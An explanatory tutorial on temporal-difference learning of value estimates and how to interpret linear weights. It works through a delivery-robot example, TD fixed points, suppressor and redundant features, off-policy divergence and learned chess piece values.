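# How to read a value estimate learned by temporal differences: linear weights, neural networks and post-hoc explanation

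## What a value estimate is and what can be asked about it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards. At each step the agent observes a situation, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and arrives in a new situation. It is never told which action is right. An action that brings no reward now may lead to a large reward later, so many reinforcement-learning systems predict how much reward will follow from each situation. This prediction is called a value estimate. It often guides behaviour directly, since an agent can act by picking the action with the highest estimate. Anyone who wants to understand or check such an agent therefore soon has questions about its value estimates.

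The situation is the *state*, and the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state is its *policy*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards that follow from some moment t, with later rewards scaled down:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the third step counts for 8.1. The true value of a state is its expected return, the average over all the ways events could go if the agent starts there and follows its policy. A *value function* assigns such a number to every state, or to every pair of a state and an action. The true value of a state depends on the policy as well as the world, so it can change when the agent starts behaving differently, even if nothing else changes.

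For example, a delivery robot might earn 10 for each parcel it delivers. It starts its shift with three bars of battery charge and two parcels, and it drives the same route every day. On the first step it delivers one parcel, on the second it drives to the other address, and on the third it delivers the remaining parcel, which ends the shift. Each step uses one bar. The return at the start is 10 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 18.1, which is also the true value because nothing varies from day to day. Partway through learning, the robot's estimates for the three states are 18, 10 and 8.

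| Moment in the shift | Battery bars | Parcels | Next reward | True value | Estimate | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 2 | 10 | 18.1 | 18 | +1.0 |
| After the first delivery | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 10 | −2.8 |
| At the second address | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 | +2.0 |

### Learning from a later estimate

The obvious way to improve an estimate is to wait and see. Monte Carlo learning lets the episode finish, adds up the return that actually followed, and moves the estimate a fraction α (the step size) of the way towards it:

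V(s) ← V(s) + α [G − V(s)]

Temporal-difference (TD) learning waits for one step only. It takes the next reward, adds the discounted estimate of the next state s′, and uses the sum as a stand-in for the return:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The quantity in brackets is the *TD error*, usually written δ. This simplest version of the method is called TD(0). At the start of the robot's shift, the Monte Carlo target is 18.1 and the error is 0.1, while the TD target is 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 and the error is 1. The targets differ because the next state's estimate is 10 when its true value is 9, and nine tenths of that mistake passes into the TD target. If the estimates don't change during the episode, the Monte Carlo error equals the discounted sum of the TD errors, here 1 − 0.9 × 2.8 + 0.81 × 2 = 0.1.

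Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988) set out the general method and gave the first proof that it converges. The idea was older. Sutton wrote that its best-known early use was in Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which corrected its evaluation of one position by comparing it with the evaluation of the next. He gave the example of a weather forecaster predicting whether it will rain on Saturday. If the forecast is 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a TD method raises the prediction for days like Monday without waiting for Saturday. Sutton called this "bootstrapping" because most of the learning is based on quantities the learner has itself learned earlier.

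Sutton used a board game to show why training on a guess can make sense even when the real outcome will soon be known. Suppose long experience has shown that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. A player reaches a new position, moves from there into the bad one, and then happens to win. Monte Carlo learning associates the new position with the win, whereas TD learning associates it with the bad position and so rates it as bad too, which is sensible because the win was luck. This argument assumes that the bad position is equally bad however the player reached it. Sutton pointed out that if the bad position always led to victory when reached from the new one, TD learning could do no better than Monte Carlo learning and might do worse. A TD estimate for a state can therefore be wrong because it relies on the estimate for the next state, even if every outcome observed from the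 state itself was favourable.

### The dial between one step and the whole return

Nothing forces a choice between one step and all of them. A learner can add up two real rewards and then fall back on an estimate, or three, or any number n. For the robot at the start of its shift the one-step target is 19, the two-step target is 10 + 0 + 0.81 × 8 = 16.48, and the three-step target is the full return, 18.1. The method TD(λ) averages all of these, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra step:

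Gᵏ-average = (1 − λ) [one-step target + λ × two-step target + λ² × three-step target + …]

Once the episode ends, the remaining weight goes to the full return. At λ = 0 only the one-step target counts, and at λ = 1 only the full return does. At λ = 0.5 the robot's target is 0.5 × 19 + 0.25 × 16.48 + 0.25 × 18.1, or about 18.15. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), an open textbook, describes the trade-off in choosing λ: full returns are right on average but can vary widely, while one-step targets vary less but carry over any error in the current estimates.

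Sutton tested the effect of λ on a random walk. A walker starts in the middle of a row of five states and steps left or right at random until it falls off one end. The learner has to predict the chance of ending on the right, which rises from 1/6 in the leftmost state to 5/6 in the rightmost. Sutton built 100 training sets of ten walks each. When he replayed each set until the predictions stopped changing, λ = 0, or TD(0), gave the smallest error and λ = 1 the largest. λ = 1 fits the outcomes in the training set as closely as possible, but TD(0) settles on the predictions that would be exactly right if the observed frequencies of each step were the true ones, and those are more accurate on new walks. With a single pass through the data, the best λ was near 0.3, because TD(0) passes information back slowly. After one walk that ends on the right, it changes only the estimate of the last state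 visited if all the estimates started equal. λ therefore affects the final estimates as well as the speed of learning, so two learners with the same data can end up with different estimates because their λ differs.

### From a table to a function

A table with one entry per state is hopeless when the state is a camera image. The usual remedy is a function v(s, w) with adjustable numbers w, its weights, and the TD update then changes the weights:

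w ← w + α [r + γv(s′, w) − v(s, w)] ∇v(s, w)

The last term, the gradient, records how much the estimate would change if each weight changed slightly. In a *linear value function* the estimate is a weighted sum of *features*, numbers computed from the state:

v(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + … + wₙxₙ(s)

The gradient is then the list of feature values, so each update changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature. The table is the special case with one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

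The robot's estimates above come from such a function, with a weight of 2 on battery bars and 6 on parcels. At the start of the shift this gives 2 × 3 + 6 × 2 = 18. The TD error there is 1, and with a step size of 0.05 the update is:

- battery weight: 2 + 0.05 × 1 × 3 = 2.15
- parcel weight: 6 + 0.05 × 1 × 2 = 6.10

The estimate for the starting state rises from 18 to 18.65. The next state uses the same weights, so its estimate also rises, from 10 to 10.4, which moves the target from 19 to 19.36. The gap between the target and the starting state's estimate shrinks to 0.71, whereas a fixed target would have left a gap of 0.35. The TD update does not account for this effect on the target, so it is not true gradient descent. The update also changes estimates for states far from where the robot was, such as the state with four bars and no parcels, whose estimate rises from 8 to 8.6. A Monte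 Carlo update from the same start would have had an error of 0.1 and produced weights of 2.015 and 6.01.

Sutton proved that linear TD(0) converges, on average, to the true predictions if the step size is small enough and no state's feature list is a weighted combination of the others'. Two features cannot meet that condition for three states, and no pair of weights gives all three values, 18.1, 9 and 10. In such a case, training approaches the TD fixed point, the weights at which the average update is zero.

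A *value network* is a neural network that outputs a value estimate. It has layers of intermediate units between the features and the output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A value network may be a separate "critic" alongside the network that chooses actions, or one output, the "value head", of a larger network. The update rule is the same as before, but the gradient now depends on the state and on all the other weights, and the general convergence guarantee no longer holds.

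### Four questions in one word

An explanation of an agent can leave out its value estimate. In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) distinguish an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes, and they argue that earlier work in their area conflated the three. A value estimate is a prediction of outcomes. Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs. The arrow at the first junction explains why the car turns right, but it doesn't affect how far the car travels, because the left-hand route is just as long. The mileage printed on the sign doesn't affect the car's steering, but an onlooker could use it to predict the length of the trip.

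Even then, "explain" covers at least four questions. Consider the robot's estimate of 10 after its first delivery.

One question is how the inputs determine the estimate. Two bars at 2 each and one parcel at 6 add up to 10. This question is only about the function, so one could answer it without watching the robot drive.

One might instead want to know which future rewards the estimate represents. The actual route gives no reward on the next step and 10 on the step after, for a discounted value of 9. The estimate of 10 doesn't contain this schedule. It would be correct for a single reward of 10 on the next step, or for a reward of 1 on every step forever, since 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Knowing that the parcel contributes 6 to the estimate doesn't distinguish between these futures.

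We can also ask which experience produced the estimate. The weights 2 and 6 result from every update so far, and bootstrapping makes the contribution of each experience harder to trace, because each target depended on estimates shaped by earlier experience.

The last question is whether the estimate is correct. It is not, because the true value is 9. Checking this takes evidence from outside the function, such as returns measured while the robot follows its policy. The TD error is a poor substitute because it can be much larger than the error in the estimate. After the first delivery, the TD error is −2.8 although the estimate is only 1 too high, and at the start of the shift it is +1 when the estimate is 0.1 too low.

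The research literature is not organized around these four questions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and finds no consensus on how to classify them. One earlier scheme it describes, by Milani and colleagues, has a category for the features that affect a decision and another that includes the past experiences behind it, which comes close to two of the four questions. The survey's own scheme sorts methods by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. It has no separate category for value estimates, so methods for explaining them are scattered among methods for explaining other things.

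### Reading a model and explaining it afterwards

A model is directly readable when a person can follow, from its own parts, how it gets from input to output. The robot's value function is directly readable because it has two features with plain names, one fixed weight for each, and a sum anyone can redo on paper. Being linear is not enough by itself, because a weighted sum of ten thousand features that nobody can name would not help anyone understand the output. Saulières calls explanations *intrinsic* when the model is interpretable by design.

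A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a trained model's output, produced after training without changing the model. It may be an *attribution*, which divides one estimate among the input features, often using Shapley values, a rule from game theory. It may also be a *surrogate*, a simpler function fitted to imitate the model's outputs. Either can misdescribe the model, a risk that reading the model's own arithmetic avoids. *Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches the model, which is separate from whether the model is right. After the robot's first delivery, the model outputs 10 but the true value is 9. A surrogate that also outputs 10 has perfect fidelity at that point, even though it is wrong by 1. A surrogate that outputs 9 is correct there but has lower fidelity.

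## What a weight in a linear value function means

In a linear value function, a weight is exactly how much the estimate changes, in any state, when its feature increases by one and the other features stay the same. If the weight on battery bars is 2, one more bar raises the delivery robot's estimate by 2, whether the robot is carrying two parcels or none. Many value functions also include a constant feature, which equals 1 in every state. Its weight is the estimate for a state whose other features are all zero.

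People who look at weights usually want to know something about the world, though, such as whether battery charge is good for the robot. To say what a learned weight means, they have to know where training takes it. The weights of 2 and 6 came from partway through learning. If the robot keeps driving the same route and updating with TD(0), they settle at about −1.37 per battery bar and 10.96 per parcel. The battery weight becomes negative, which is sensible because driving to the second address uses up a bar, yet the true value rises from 9 to 10 as the next reward gets a step closer. On a fixed route, a bar of charge mostly indicates how early in the shift it is.

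### Where TD learning settles

At the TD fixed point the average update is zero, which gives one equation for every feature i:

average of xᵢ(s) × [R + γv(s′) − v(s)] = 0

In matrix form, the fixed-point equations are Mw = c, so the fixed point is w = M⁻¹c. Here M is the average of x(s)[x(s) − γx(s′)]ᵀ, c is the average of R x(s), and R is the next reward. Both averages count each state as often as the agent visits it.

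The robot visits each of its three states once per shift. With w₁ for the battery weight and w₂ for the parcel weight, summing over the three states gives

6.8w₁ + 4.5w₂ = 40

4.5w₁ + 3.3w₂ = 30

and the solution is −1.37 and 10.96. The estimates come out at 17.81, 8.22 and 9.59, against true values of 18.1, 9 and 10. The TD errors are −0.41, +0.41 and +0.41, so none of them has gone away. They only cancel: multiplied by the battery values 3, 2 and 1 they add up to zero, and so they do when multiplied by the parcel counts 2, 1 and 1.

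*Policy Evaluation with Temporal Differences* (Dann, Neumann and Peters, 2014) describes this condition as a lack of correlation between the TD error and the features. It gives an example in which the condition holds but the estimates are inaccurate. Two states have rewards of −0.8 and 1.2, either state is equally likely to come next, and the discount factor is 0.8, so the true values are 0 and 2. If the only feature is a constant, TD learning settles on 1 for both states. The quantity that TD learning minimizes is then zero, although both estimates are off by 1.

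In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved that training reaches the fixed point with probability one for every λ between 0 and 1, even when the function has fewer weights than states. This had been an open question for years. Their theorem assumes a discount factor below 1 and a process that runs forever, can get from any state to any other, and does not lock into a fixed cycle. No feature may be a weighted sum of the others, since many different sets of weights would then produce the same estimates. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The learner must also update on states in the proportions in which the process visits them. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that the weights can otherwise grow without limit.

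They also bounded the error. Take the root mean square error of the estimates, counting each state by how often the process visits it, and compare it with the smallest error that any weights could achieve with the same features:

error at the fixed point ≤ (1 − λγ) / (1 − γ) × smallest possible error

At λ = 1 the factor is 1, so TD(1) finds the best weights. At λ = 0 it is 1 / (1 − γ), which is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99.

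The argument for λ = 0 is short. Let T be the operation that replaces every estimate with the expected TD target, and let Π be the operation that finds the closest linear function. The fixed point v satisfies v = ΠTv: compute the targets, fit a linear function to them, and the same function comes back. The true values V satisfy V = TV. Applying T brings any two value functions closer together by a factor of at least γ, because averaging over next states can't increase the root mean square distance when visits follow their natural frequencies. Applying Π never moves two functions apart. So the distance from v to the best linear function, ΠV, is at most γ times the distance from v to V. Adding the distance from ΠV to V gives

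error ≤ smallest possible error + γ × error

and rearranging gives the factor 1 / (1 − γ). The two distances are in fact at right angles, so Pythagoras' theorem applies and the factor improves to 1 / √(1 − γ²). That is about 2.3 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy credited the sharper bound to V. Papavassiliou in a footnote, where the general factor is (1 − λγ) / √((1 − γ)(1 + γ − 2λγ)). The λ = 0 case remains a standard result, and *A Finite Sample Analysis of Distributional TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses it in its review of linear TD learning.

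The bound seems to favour a high λ, whereas λ = 0 did best in Sutton's random walk with repeated training. The two results concern different sources of error. Sutton's learner had a weight for every state, so it could represent the true predictions, and its errors came from having only ten walks to learn from. The bound applies to unlimited experience and concerns the error left when the features can't represent the true values. If the features can represent them, the smallest possible error is zero and TD(λ) finds the true values for any λ.

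The bound limits only the average error over states, so the estimate for a rarely visited state may be far off, and the error in any individual weight is not bounded.

### The model of the world inside the weights

The fixed-point equations can be rearranged so that every weight has a meaning of its own. Suppose that an analyst ignores values altogether and fits two sets of ordinary linear regressions to the agent's experience. One predicts the next reward from the current features, with a coefficient rᵢ on feature i. The others predict the features of the next state, and Pᵢⱼ is the coefficient on feature i in the prediction of feature j. Together they form a crude model of the world, which the analyst can run forwards: predict the reward, predict the next features, predict the reward from those, and so on. The discounted total is a weighted sum of the starting features, with weights

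w = r + γPr + γ²P²r + … = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. Parr, Li and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, proved that these weights are identical to the TD fixed point. Learning values directly and solving a linear model built from the same features give the same function.

The proof takes a few lines. Sutton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2012), in *Dyna-Style Planning with Linear Function Approximation and Prioritized Sweeping*, give a version for a finite set of observed transitions. Let C be the sum of x xᵀ over the transitions, N the sum of x x′ᵀ, and q the sum of R x, where x and x′ are the feature lists before and after each transition. By the usual formula for least squares, the regression coefficients are r = C⁻¹q and P = C⁻¹N. The TD fixed point satisfies

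q + γNw − Cw = 0

Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives r + γPw − w = 0, and therefore w = (I − γP)⁻¹ r. Each step is reversible, so the two sets of equations have the same solutions. The proof requires C to be invertible, which it is when no feature is redundant in the data. The infinite sum also has to converge, and Parr and colleagues point out that it may not, because P contains regression coefficients rather than probabilities, so repeated predictions can grow faster than discounting shrinks them.

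For a single feature, the theorem reads

wᵢ = rᵢ + γ(Pᵢ₁w₁ + Pᵢ₂w₂ + …)

A feature's weight is its long-run worth in a linear model that TD learning never explicitly builds. The weight equals the amount one unit of the feature adds to the model's predicted next reward, plus the discounted worth of the features it adds to the predicted next state.

For the robot, the reward regression has coefficients of −10 per battery bar and 20 per parcel, which reproduce the rewards of 10, 0 and 10 exactly. In the regressions for the next state, an extra bar now predicts one more bar and one more parcel a step later. The battery weight is therefore −10 + 0.9 × (−1.37 + 10.96) = −1.37. This does not mean that charge creates parcels, because the regressions are fitted to three observed transitions and P is not a list of causes.

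Sutton and colleagues studied agents that learn the regressions as an explicit model, generate imaginary transitions from it, and apply TD updates to those transitions as if they were real. Under mild conditions on the model, the weights converge to the same values whichever feature lists the imaginary transitions start from, provided those lists span the feature space. At those weights the TD error is zero on every imaginary transition. The TD fixed point therefore gives exact values for the world that the implicit model describes, and any error comes from the difference between that world and the real one.

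Parr and colleagues divide that difference into two parts. The expected TD error in a state, or Bellman error, equals the model's error in predicting the reward, plus γ times the sum of its errors in predicting the next features, each multiplied by that feature's weight. The robot's model predicts the rewards and the next number of parcels perfectly, but its prediction of the next battery level is off by a third of a bar in every state. Multiplying that third by γ (0.9) and the battery weight (1.37) gives 0.41, the size of the TD errors above.

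A value function can be correct even when its implicit model is wrong. Parr and colleagues give the example of a single feature that equals the true value in every state. TD learning gives it a weight of 1, so all the estimates are right. For the robot, this feature would be 18.1, 9 and 10 in the three states. The implicit model would predict a reward of about 5 after the first delivery, where the actual reward is 0, and a next feature value of about 4.5 instead of 10. These two errors cancel exactly in the value estimate. The breakdown of a weight into immediate reward and later worth therefore may not match what actually happens.

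The features determine which of the two errors is larger. In a chain of 50 states, Parr and colleagues tried features that predict their own next values perfectly, and all of the error was in the reward. With features built from the reward, there was no reward error once the first feature was included, and all the remaining error was in predicting the next features. The theorem also holds for features learned by a neural network, as long as the value is a weighted sum of them. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this for learned descriptions of state-action pairs and adds that the implicit model's errors limit the error in the values. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026) uses both results.

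### One feature, two signs

A three-state example shows how much a weight's meaning depends on how the function was trained. State A leads to B with a reward of −1. B ends the episode with a reward of 10, and C ends it with a reward of 0. Half the episodes start in A and half in C. With no discounting (γ = 1), the true values of A, B and C are 9, 10 and 0.

The value function has a constant feature and a feature f, which is 1 in A and 0 in B and C. States with identical features, such as B and C, are called *aliased states*, and the function has to give them the same estimate.

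Monte Carlo learning fits the returns by least squares. The agent visits B and C equally often, so the constant gets a weight of 5, the average of the returns 10 and 0. The return from A is always 9, so f gets a weight of +4.

In TD(0), the equation for f involves only the TD error in A, the one state where f isn't zero:

−1 + v(B) − v(A) = 0

The estimate for B is the constant's weight, and the estimate for A is the constant's weight plus the weight of f. The constant's weight cancels in the difference between them, leaving −1 as the weight of f. The constant's equation requires the TD errors in the three states to add up to zero. The error in A is zero, so the errors in B and C must cancel, which again gives the constant a weight of 5. The estimate for A is therefore 5 − 1 = 4.

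The theorem as stated above doesn't cover undiscounted episodes that end, although Tsitsiklis and Van Roy note that their analysis extends to them. We can check this example directly. The average update moves the weight of f towards −1 whatever the constant is, and the constant then moves to 5. More experience would not help, because only the starting state is random in this example.

| | A | B | C | Constant | Weight of f |
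|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 9 | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| Monte Carlo | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | +4 |
| TD(λ) with λ = 0.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| TD(0) | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | −1 |

The implicit model explains why f has a weight of −1. Its reward regression predicts 5 for B and C, the average of 10 and 0, and −1 for A, so the coefficient on f is −6. The state after A always has a constant feature of 1 and f = 0, whereas after B and C the episode ends and all features are zero. So f predicts one more unit of the constant at the next step, and that unit has a weight of 5. Compared with the average of B and C, A gives 6 less reward immediately and 5 more afterwards, so the weight on f is −6 + 5 = −1.

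This model predicts every transition correctly, and its only mistake is to predict a reward of 5 in both B and C. If those were the real rewards, A would be worth exactly 4. Parr and colleagues proved that whenever the features predict their own next values perfectly, the TD solution equals the value function of the real transitions with the model's approximate rewards. The TD error in A is zero at this solution, even though the estimate for A is 5 too low. The error appears one step later, in B, where the TD error is +5 on every visit. TD(0) uses it to update only the constant, and the −5 in C cancels it.

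With λ above zero, part of the error in B affects the weight of f. The one-step target for A is 4 and the full return is 9, so the TD(λ) target is 4 + 5λ. Subtracting the constant's 5 gives f a weight of −1 + 5λ, which changes sign at λ = 0.2. Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 would change the weight from −0.5 to +0.5, with the same features and experience.

Both signs reflect real differences in true value. The Monte Carlo weight of +4 is the true value of A minus the average true value of the states without f (9 − 5). The TD(0) weight of −1 is the true value of A minus that of the state that follows it (9 − 10), but it would mislead an agent that could choose to start in A or C. With the Monte Carlo estimates of 9 for A and 5 for C, the agent would start in A and collect 9. With the TD(0) estimates of 4 and 5, it would start in C and collect nothing. The root mean square error, the usual measure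 of accuracy, differs little by comparison, at 4.1 for Monte Carlo learning and 5 for TD(0).

Both functions are easy to read, with only two weights and one addition each. Their weights imply different answers about whether f is good because training fitted the functions to different targets, and the weights don't show which target was used. A reader who has only the features and the weights can't tell whether the −1 compares A with the states that lack f or with the next state.

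The disagreement disappears if the features can represent the true values. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy RL* (2025) shows that weights which reproduce the true values exactly, if any exist, always satisfy the TD equations. With a third feature that is 1 only in B, Monte Carlo learning and TD(λ), for every λ, give the constant a weight of 0, f a weight of 9 and the new feature a weight of 10. The weight of f is now +9 because the comparison is with C alone.

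Opposite signs can also occur without aliased states. In *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning*, Bertsekas (1995) used a row of 50 states in which every episode starts in state 50 and moves down one state at a time. The only feature is the state's number, so no states are aliased. The example uses costs instead of rewards, and each step costs 1 except the first, out of state 50, which costs −49. The true remaining cost is therefore 49 in state 49, 48 in state 48 and so on, but 0 in state 50. A straight line fits this well everywhere except at state 50, and TD(1), which fits the full returns, gives the feature a weight of 0.94.

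TD(0) gives the feature a weight of −0.96. Neighbouring states differ by 1 in the feature, so the TD error on a step is the cost of that step minus the weight. The weight at the fixed point is therefore an average of the step costs, with each cost counted in proportion to its state's number. The cost of −49 has the most influence because it belongs to the highest-numbered state. In state 49, where the true remaining cost is 49, the TD(0) estimate is about −47. Bertsekas also tried a method that minimizes the squares of the expected TD errors, and it gives the same feature a weight of 0.

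## When linear weights can be read and when they mislead

A linear weight always gives the change in the estimate per unit of its feature. People usually want to learn more from the weights, such as which feature matters most, whether a feature is good or bad, or what the agent has learned about its world. For these readings, the features need known meanings and comparable units, and there must be few enough to look through. No feature should be predictable from the others, and no important one should be missing. The reader also has to know which states the learner trained on.

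### Names, units and missing features

A programmer chooses a feature's name, and the name may not describe what the feature tracks. The delivery robot's battery bars, for example, mostly tracked time. A short name can also hide a long computation. *Learning to Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, 2000) describes a chess program, KnightCap, with a feature named THREAT. The program computes it with a small search that considers only captures and lets each piece move once. Someone who doesn't know this can read the weight correctly and still not know what the feature measures.

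A weight depends on its feature's units, but this is easier to correct for. If the robot reported its charge in percent, with 25 points to a bar, the battery weight of −1.37 would become −0.055 and every estimate would stay the same. To compare the importance of features, the reader therefore has to multiply the size of each weight by how much its feature varies. Over the robot's three states, charge varies by two bars, which moves the estimate by 2.74. The parcel count varies by only one, but that moves the estimate by 10.96. Units also affect the speed of learning, because each TD update to a weight is proportional to its feature's value. Partway through training, a feature that takes large values may be close to its final effect on the estimate while one that takes small values is still far from its own.

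A missing feature changes the weights on the features that remain. Without the parcel counter, battery bars are the robot's only feature, and the fixed-point equation becomes 6.8w = 40, which gives a battery weight of 5.88 instead of −1.37. In the robot's experience a fuller battery goes with more parcels, so the battery weight now includes part of the parcels' value. This weight is reasonable for prediction, since a robot with three bars does have more deliveries ahead of it than one with a single bar, but it would badly mislead anyone deciding whether to charge the battery. The weight of −1 in the A-B-C example also came from a missing feature, one that separates B from C.

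### Features that repeat one another

Suppose the robot has two parcel counters that always agree, with weights w₂ and w₃. Both features have the same value x in every state, so every TD update adds the same amount to both weights:

w₂ ← w₂ + αδx

w₃ ← w₃ + αδx

TD learning never changes the difference w₂ − w₃. Only the sum affects the estimate, and learning takes it to 10.96, the old parcel weight. If one robot's weights both start at 0, they end at 5.48 each. If a second robot's weights start at 20 and 0, they end at 15.48 and −4.52. The two robots give identical estimates in every state, yet the second robot's weights make one parcel counter look good and the other bad.

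The convergence theorem of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy excluded redundant features of this kind. *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) removed that restriction. It showed that all the TD fixed points give essentially the same estimates, and that the averaged learning process ends at a point that depends on the initial weights. *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2025) added the first convergence rates for this case. Redundancy is therefore fairly harmless to the estimates, so a designer who looks only at the estimates may never notice it.

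If two copies of a feature use different units, the units affect how much each copy contributes to the estimate. Suppose the robot has its battery charge both in bars and in percent, with one bar equal to 25 percent, and both weights start at zero. The percent feature is 25 times as large as the bar feature, and each update changes its weight 25 times as much, so it contributes 625 times as much to the estimate.

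Features that are nearly copies of each other cause a milder version of the problem. If the two parcel counters disagree on one visit in a thousand, only those visits can change the difference between their weights, so the difference may stay near its starting value for a long time. Once it settles, it reflects a few unusual states, perhaps ones in which a counter was broken.

### Features that cancel noise

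A feature can also get a large weight without carrying any information about the return. Imagine a different robot that earns 10 on its next step for every parcel on board and then stops, so that its true value is 10 times the number of parcels. It has no parcel counter. It has a scale under its tray, and each parcel weighs a kilogram, but rainwater collects in the tray and adds to the reading. A separate gauge measures the water in kilograms. The true value is then

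10 × scale reading − 10 × gauge reading

TD learning finds these weights because they reproduce the true values exactly. The gauge has a weight of −10, equal in magnitude to the scale's, although rain has no effect on the robot's rewards. The weight subtracts the water from the scale reading. A person who took it as a fact about the world would wrongly conclude that the robot should avoid rain.

Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues drew attention to the danger for people who interpret linear models in 2014, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* gives a compact version of their argument. The target y is a signal, the first feature mixes the signal with a disturbance, and the second feature contains only the disturbance:

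x₁ = a₁ × signal + d₁ × disturbance

x₂ = d₂ × disturbance

Solving for the signal gives x₁ a weight of 1/a₁ and x₂ a weight of −d₁/(a₁d₂). The size of the second weight grows without limit as d₂ approaches zero, even though x₂ alone predicts y no better than chance.

An uninformative feature can get a large weight even when it cancels only part of the noise in the informative one. *Explainable AI needs formalization* restates an example from Haufe and colleagues in which the noise in the two features is correlated but not identical. If the noise has standard deviation s₁ in the informative feature and s₂ in the uninformative one, with correlation c, the best weight on the uninformative feature is −c × s₁/s₂ times the weight on the informative one. When c is 0.8 and s₁ is ten times s₂, the uninformative feature's weight is eight times as large as the informative feature's and has the opposite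 sign.

Haufe and colleagues also proposed replacing each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, uses this method for this reason. For the rain gauge, the covariance is zero if rain and parcels are unrelated, because the output depends only on the parcels. Unlike the weight, the covariance describes which features rise and fall with the estimate, so a feature that has zero weight can still have a large covariance if it is correlated with one that the function uses. Predicting what the robot would do if the gauge broke still requires the weight of −10.

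### The states behind the weights

When the features can't represent the true values exactly, the weights are a compromise between states, and frequently visited states count for more. For example, when battery bars are the robot's only feature, the battery weight falls from 5.88 to 4.55 if two shifts out of three begin at the second state, with two bars and one parcel. The rewards and the route are otherwise unchanged. With both features, the same change only moves the battery weight from −1.37 to −1.19, because two features fit the three states much better.

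The problem is more serious in off-policy training, where the agent learns the value of one policy from states that another policy visited. Consider two states with a single feature, equal to 1 in the first and 2 in the second. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. The first state leads to the second, but the learner trains only on that transition. With γ = 0.9 the update is

w ← w + α(0.9 × 2w − w) = (1 + 0.8α)w

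Each update raises the estimate for the first state, but it raises the target even more. With a step size α of 0.1, the weight w grows about 2,200-fold in 100 updates. On-policy training would also update the second state. If the episode ends there, the second state's update subtracts 4αw from the weight, which is more than the first state's update adds.

A smaller step size would only slow the weights' growth. *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy RL* shows that learning converges exactly when the fixed-point equations have a solution and repeated expected updates don't push the weights away from it. On-policy TD learning meets these conditions if the step size is small enough, even with redundant features. Off-policy training may not, and if the weights keep growing, their final values depend mostly on when training was stopped.

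### Five weights for chess pieces

Chess is a good test of how well learned weights can be read, because people already have piece values to compare them with. Beginners learn that a knight or a bishop is worth about three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. In 1997 Beal and Smith published a method for a program to learn such values by playing against itself. Smith (2000), in *Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains*, reports the experiments in detail.

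The program had five features, one for each type of piece except the king. Each feature was the number of such pieces on one side minus the number on the other. A sigmoid function turned the weighted sum v into a probability of winning:

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ)

A win counted as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, with no other rewards and no discounting, so P was the value estimate. The logarithm of the odds of winning, v, is a linear function of the features, but P is not. In one run the pawn weight was 0.60, so each extra pawn multiplied the estimated odds by e⁰·⁶, or about 1.8. A side two pawns ahead had v = 1.2 and an estimated 77% chance of winning. One extra pawn raised the estimate from 50% to 65% in a level position, but added less than a tenth of a percentage point for a side already a queen ahead.

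All five weights started at 1, so a queen initially counted the same as a pawn. The program looked four half-moves ahead and chose at random among equally rated moves. The learning rule compared the predictions from successive moves, each taken from the position at the end of the search's best line of play. Smith made five runs of 10,000 games and averaged the weights over the last fifth of each run. The table shows the results with the pawn set to 1.

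| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Learned, 3 half-moves ahead | 1 | 1.75 | 2.31 | 3.88 | 8.08 |
| Learned, 4 half-moves ahead | 1 | 2.72 | 3.38 | 4.97 | 11.49 |
| Learned, 6 half-moves ahead | 1 | 2.91 | 3.49 | 5.08 | 10.68 |
| Learned with weights for squares (half-board) | 1 | 2.67 | 3.07 | 4.72 | 9.39 |

The values learned at four half-moves are close to the textbook values, except that the queen's is higher. The program also played better with them, scoring 58% or 59% with each run's weights in 2,000-game matches against the same program using the textbook values. The five runs agreed fairly well, with rook values between 4.57 and 5.29.

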